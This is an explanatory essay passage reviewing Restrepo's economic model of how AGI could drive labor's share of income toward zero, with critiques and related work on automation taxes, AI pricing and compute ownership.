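The difference between automating all tasks and almost all of them matters in earlier work too. In one simulation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. Workers still receive about two-thirds of income in the long run, because the few tasks left to them are essential and become very expensive. In a footnote, they credit Restrepo with showing that labor's share can fall to zero even in this setting if automation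 is fast enough. His own model has a finite list of tasks, so computers eventually automate the last bottleneck.

### How far away the limit is

Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54. His figure for one human brain is 10^16 to 10^18.

The first of these numbers is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, based on its rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. Together, the chips could perform roughly 2 × 10^22 operations per second, or twenty times Restrepo's figure, not counting ordinary computers and phones.

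Eight billion human brains would still have 4,000 to 400,000 times as much capacity. *Fortune* gave 10^18 as the capacity of all human brains combined, but that is the high estimate for one brain. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers reached 10^18 in 2007.

If AGI needed as much compute as a brain to replace each person, labor's share could remain high for some time after AGI arrived. Li's data analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the year. At that pace, the upper limit on the labor share would fall below 1% about 13 to 18 years after the end of 2025. If compute grew by 20% a year, it would take about 71 to 96 years. These figures are rough because a machine may need far more or far less compute to do a job than a brain uses.

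They help judge a disagreement about what the result means in practice. Benzell thinks there is a greater than 90% chance of a very large fall in the labor share within a century of AGI, from about 60% to perhaps 5–20%, but a less than 10% chance that it drops below 1%. Fradkin also considers a share below 1% unlikely. Benzell's main reason is that some jobs require a human by definition, such as the priest's role in a Jewish ceremony where the father of a firstborn son gives five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin replied that he could easily imagine a virtual priest. Such work could keep the share above 1%, but if computers can do everything else, a century is enough time for the share to fall below that level, even if compute grows much more slowly than it does now.

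### When AI also does the science

So far, growth has come only from adding compute. Restrepo also considers an economy in which computers can do all scientific work. Output is then multiplied by a level of technology, Z, which research improves. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and β measures how quickly. Without AGI, the number of human researchers limits long-run progress. With it, research effort grows along with compute. Writing g_Q for the growth rate of compute, the long-run growth rates are:

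growth of technology = g_Q/β

growth of output = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, technology grows by 5% and output by 15%. Output would grow by 10% if all compute went to production, and by only 5% if it all went to science. Restrepo also derives the best way to divide compute between production and science. If people discount the future by 2% a year and value each percentage gain in income equally, science should get about 29% of compute in this example in the long run. Its share should be higher in the early years if technology lags behind what the available compute could achieve.

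Growth stays at 15% rather than exploding because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a constant rate. He notes that growth would explode only if compute did too. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model how the economy produces compute, and doing so can reverse the result.

Suppose society spends a fixed share of output on new compute, at a constant cost per unit. Without automated science, growth would be steady, at a rate that depends on how much people reinvest. With automated science, output is roughly proportional to technology times compute, so the growth rate of compute is proportional to the level of technology. Better technology makes compute grow faster, which speeds up research and improves technology further. The economy settles into a path on which technology grows 1/(1 + β) times as fast as compute. If β is 2 and compute starts out growing by 10% a year on this path,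 technology starts out growing by 3.3% a year and doubles in 15 years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so output would become infinite after 30 years. With a higher β, this would still happen, but later.

Aghion and colleagues had found similar explosions in models where the economy builds its machines out of its own output. If machines produce all goods and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises forever but remains finite at any given time. If machines do all the research while people still produce the goods, output can become infinite in finite time, but only if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly (in Restrepo's terms, if β is below 1). If machines do both, output can become infinite in finite time no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

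Infinite output is impossible, so the cost of compute would have to rise or some other limit would have to take effect. Aghion and colleagues suggest that growth depends more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well. Computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War without speeding up economic growth. The laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient power plants can become. Money may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI expected annual spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It concluded that the leading labs could not keep quadrupling their compute every year for long unless AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

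## Who gains, how the change unfolds and what policy could do

Workers can earn as much as before, or more, even when the labor share is close to zero. In the two-task example, total pay rises from 10 before AGI to 12.5 after it. Restrepo argues that total pay can never fall below its pre-AGI level, because workers could always form a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they did before.

### The no-AGI zone

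The argument assumes a competitive market, in which no reallocation of workers could raise total output. Suppose a small cross-section of the workforce, say 5%, moves to a zone without AI. Under constant returns, these workers would produce 5% of what the whole workforce produced before AGI, when all income went to labor. The rest of the economy would lose what they had added to output, which equals their pay in a competitive market. Since the move cannot raise total output, this loss must be at least as large as the zone's output. Workers as a group therefore earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they would in the zone.

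In the example, two workers, one from each task, would produce √(1 × 1) = 1 in the zone. In the AGI economy, they earn a total of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

The guarantee covers only workers' total earnings. Workers in the first task earned 0.5 before AGI and earn 0.25 after it. Moving to the zone would not help them, because the zone also needs workers from the second task, who earn 1 elsewhere, and paying them that much would use up everything the zone produces.

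Restrepo acknowledges that the argument also fails if production needs a scarce input other than labor and compute. If it needs land, for example, the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Suppose output is √(M × land), where M is what the two tasks produce together and there are 10 units of land. Before AGI, M is 10, and workers and landowners receive 5 each. When Q is 950, M is 250 and output is 50. Landowners then receive 25, the owners of compute 23.75 and workers 1.25. The zone cannot protect the workers because rents have risen fivefold.

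Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the total income from wages and land would still rise, as it does here, from 10 to 26.25, and people own land just as they own their labor. But many people own their labor and no land, so this reply offers them little reassurance.

### Two paths to AGI

How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. On a compute-binding path, developers know how to automate a task before the economy has enough compute to make it worthwhile. On an algorithm-binding path, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone discovers how.

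Suppose developers can already automate both tasks in the example, and compute grows from zero. As before, all the compute goes to the first task until Q reaches 30.

| Compute (Q) | Wage in first task | Wage in second task | Total pay | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 12.5 | 20 |

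One wage slides, the other climbs, and total pay rises smoothly to its limit, which is A times the workers' compute-equivalent units, or 0.25 × 50. (Restrepo's formal statements about the two paths leave out A, which would make the limit 50.)

Wages are less steady for workers who can do several tasks. Compute first takes over the task that is easiest for machines, and these workers' wages fall while they move to harder ones. Their wages then recover until compute reaches the next task. These results assume that all work is a bottleneck and that more compute in one part of the economy makes labor elsewhere more valuable.

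Now suppose the economy already has 990 units of compute but nobody knows how to use them for either task.

| Tasks automated | Wage in first task | Wage in second task | Total pay | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 |
| First only | 0.05 | 5.00 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1.00 | 12.5 | 260 |

The first discovery cuts one group's pay by 90% and raises the other's tenfold, because the second task is now the only thing holding back production. The second discovery ends that advantage. Output more than doubles, but total pay falls by 75%. If the discoveries had come in the opposite order, workers in the first task would have temporarily earned about 2.5 each, and those in the second about 0.1. Workers' pay on this path depends on the order of discoveries, which they can hardly plan for.

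This drop supports an objection from Thompson and colleagues, who point out that Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's economy to full automation, and note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

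A zone that kept today's technology would not restore the guarantee. In the example, suppose that after the second discovery a tenth of the workers left for such a zone with a tenth of the compute and automated only the first task. They would produce 10, but outside the zone their labor would earn 1.25 and their compute 24.75, for a total of 26. The argument now holds only for the sum of wages and compute income, so workers who own no compute can lose.

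### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the transition in an economy that builds its machines out of savings. Tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do all those below a threshold that rises over time. A unit of capital does as much work as a worker in any task that machines can do. At first, automation raises wages because people remain scarce in the other tasks. As those tasks dwindle, people crowd into them, until a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. This happens when:

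share of tasks automated = capital / (capital + labor)

With ten units of capital per worker, the point comes when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before automation reaches that point. Wages can therefore collapse while there are still tasks that machines cannot do.

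In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the end. If it takes five, they collapse after about three. If some tasks always remain for people, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. With the parameter values Korinek and Suh use, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take on 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and cannot keep growing if machines take on 18% or more. A sudden burst of automation can also make wages collapse temporarily. In one simulation, they begin to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again.

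These collapses are consistent with Restrepo's guarantee, because wages fall only to what people would earn if machines did nothing. In the simulations that level is 0.5, while the starting wage, which earlier automation has already raised, works out at about 1.4, so wages end up about 64% lower than at the start. Thompson and colleagues' objection about the baseline can therefore matter a great deal.

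Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even in their mildest scenario, in which machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year.

Automated science could instead raise wages. In Restrepo's model, better technology makes both workers and compute more productive. In the earlier example with automated science, wages would therefore grow by 5% a year in the long run, a third as fast as output. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research can make wages grow again after a collapse. Workers could then become steadily richer while their share of income fell toward zero.

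### Reasons to expect a slower transition

Thompson and colleagues think the AGI economy may take a long time to arrive because AI performance on some tasks improves only slightly when developers use much more compute. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether AI can work out and apply unfamiliar rules. The best AI score at the time was 16%, against a human average of 62%, even though developers had increased spending per question more than a thousandfold. AI systems have since passed the human average, so this test no longer supports the argument, though other tasks may.

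They also point to slowing progress in general-purpose microprocessors, whose annual performance improvement fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. These figures are old and leave out the specialized chips that run most AI. The recent 2.6-fold annual growth in AI computing capacity shows no such slowdown, although it also depends on rapidly rising spending. Better algorithms can get more out of that spending. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute for training language models, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

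Thompson and colleagues' most durable argument is that using AI can remain more expensive than employing people long after it becomes technically possible. A study they cite found that people would remain the cheaper choice for many computer vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The delay depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If AI costs a thousand times as much as a worker, it takes ten years to become as cheap when its cost halves every year, but three when its cost falls tenfold every year. Thompson and colleagues add that if costs fall too slowly, investors may stop adding compute. Restrepo's second premise would then fail, and the labor share might never approach zero.

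A slow transition would give workers more time to adjust, but Restrepo's model makes adjustment too easy. In it, workers move at once to the best-paid task their skills allow, and nobody is unemployed. *Skill mismatch and structural unemployment*, which he wrote as a doctoral student, models a harder process in which new jobs require skills that many workers lack. Firms struggle to find suitable workers, so they create fewer of these jobs. This raises unemployment even among workers who already have the skills, and gives everyone else less reason to learn them. A recession makes the problem larger and longer-lasting.

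More recently, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) brought back some of this friction by modeling the years to 2030 with displaced workers who have to search for jobs in other occupations. It considers modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point.

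### Slowing automation with a temporary tax

Under the no-AGI-zone argument, workers' total pay is protected, so they could protect themselves individually by sharing it. If the 20 workers in the algorithm-binding example had agreed to pool their wages, each would earn about 2.5 after the first discovery and 0.63 after the second, both more than the original 0.5. No market offers such a contract, and Restrepo calls helping workers share these risks a central policy question.

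Restrepo has studied one imperfect substitute with Nils Lehr, an economist at the International Monetary Fund. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo 2024), first released in 2022, shows that a temporary tax on automation can help when workers need time to change jobs. Displaced workers have to match the price of the machine, so a tax on the machine raises their pay. If a machine does the work for $15 an hour, a 10% tax lets them earn $16.50. The tax should fall over time, because workers gradually leave the affected jobs while production relies more on the machines.

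Lehr and Restrepo applied this to American workers in routine jobs after 1985. They estimate that only 2.7% of workers left the affected jobs each year, a rate that would leave about three-quarters still there after a decade. The affected workers' income fell by 12% by 2000 and recovered by 2025. The best policy would have been a tax of 7.5–10% on automation technology from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out. The tax would have eliminated these workers' overall losses, which Lehr and Restrepo put at 1–3% of lifetime welfare.

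They do not recommend slowing invention. A small tax discourages only the uses of a machine that barely save money, so society loses little. Slower technical progress makes every machine less productive, and they find no benefit from it in this case. They also find that the tax remains useful alongside income taxes and a safety net, because these cannot target the people displaced by automation.

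This reasoning is weaker in one respect under AGI. The tax gives workers time to move to jobs where wages are rising, and in Lehr and Restrepo's model everyone eventually earns more than before. In the two-task example, wages in the first task never recover, and better-paid work elsewhere may be the next to lose its scarcity. Korinek and Suh instead consider slowing automation permanently. They calculate that, on their 20-year path to full automation, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start slowing automation in about year 14. Wages would then keep rising, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

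### How AI companies should set prices

OpenAI and Anthropic, which Restrepo advises, both say they want to benefit society as well as make money. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask what prices such a company should charge if it alone controls an AI that can replace workers. The *Journal of Monetary Economics* published the paper in 2026. Their answer modifies a standard rule for monopoly prices:

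(price − cost) / price = M / ε

Here ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. A company that cares only about profit sets M at 1. Concern for efficiency lowers M toward 0, where the price equals the cost of running the AI and more people can afford it. Concern for displaced workers raises M, because a higher price slows their replacement.

Lehr and Restrepo calculated prices for 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do the work at half the cost of a worker and that 4% of affected workers changed jobs each year. The table shows how far above cost each price would be. A company with broad aims cares about profit, general welfare and stable wages.

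| Who sets the price | At first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Company that cares only about profit | 32% | 50% |
| Company that cares about profit and efficiency | 15% | 20% |
| Company with broad aims, low-paid jobs | 33% | 20% |
| Company with broad aims, high-paid jobs | 15% | 20% |
| Government that cares about welfare and stable wages, low-paid jobs | 7% | 0% |
| Government that cares about welfare and stable wages, high-paid jobs | under 1% | 0% |

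The last two rows also show what the best tax on AI would be if companies sold it at cost. A monopolist already charges far more than that, so Lehr and Restrepo argue against adding a tax. A tax would hurt customers, whose access to AI is already too limited, and protect workers only a little more.

Concern for poorer households changes these prices surprisingly little. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, but many live with someone who earns more, and their households are on average at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households have no earnings that AI could reduce.

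The case against a tax depends on AI being sold by a monopolist. Lehr and Restrepo show that competition pushes prices toward cost, and protecting workers then becomes the main reason to raise them. *Optimal Gradualism* recommends a tax because it assumes competitive suppliers, so the two papers are consistent. Several companies now sell similar AI models, which makes the monopoly case a doubtful guide to current policy. Even if a monopolist's markup and a tax raised prices equally, shareholders would keep the markup, whereas a government could use the tax revenue to support displaced workers.

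### Who owns the compute

Taxes on automation and careful pricing matter mainly during the transition. Restrepo suggests that once most income goes to compute, governments could either redistribute it through a universal income or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share the returns widely.

When Q is 950 in the example, the owners of compute receive 237.5. A tenth of that, shared equally among the 20 workers, would give each about 1.2, nearly five times the wage in the first task. As compute grew, that tenth would be worth more every year, while wages stayed the same.

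The comparison with land is imperfect because land exists whether or not anyone earns a return on it, while someone has to build data centers and replace their chips. Restrepo's model takes the growth of compute as given, so taxing income from compute doesn't slow that growth in the model. If investors decide how much compute to build, a heavy tax could slow its growth and leave less to share. A government could buy compute itself, but it would first have to find the money.

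Politics may be the harder problem. Thompson and colleagues warn that AI owners could use their wealth to gain overwhelming political power. Restrepo assumes that pay reflects what workers add to output, but that might then no longer be true, and people could need transfers to maintain their standard of living. Those transfers would depend on a political system in which the owners had most of the influence. Workers would also have less bargaining power. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse. In the example with Q at 9,950, the same stoppage would reduce output by 0.25%.

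Restrepo also sees this as a loss of meaning. Work has provided recognition as well as income, because people could see that their efforts made society better off. In an AGI economy, he writes, "we would not be missed," which gives his paper its title. He still expects that supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance, could remain familiar and meaningful.

Thompson and colleagues add that people may want creative or challenging work for its own sake more as they become richer. Full automation would frustrate that wish unless AI gave them other ways to satisfy it. Restrepo's point is strongest for people who value their work because it contributes to general prosperity. Teachers may care more that their own students would miss them, which depends on whether the students would rather learn from a machine.
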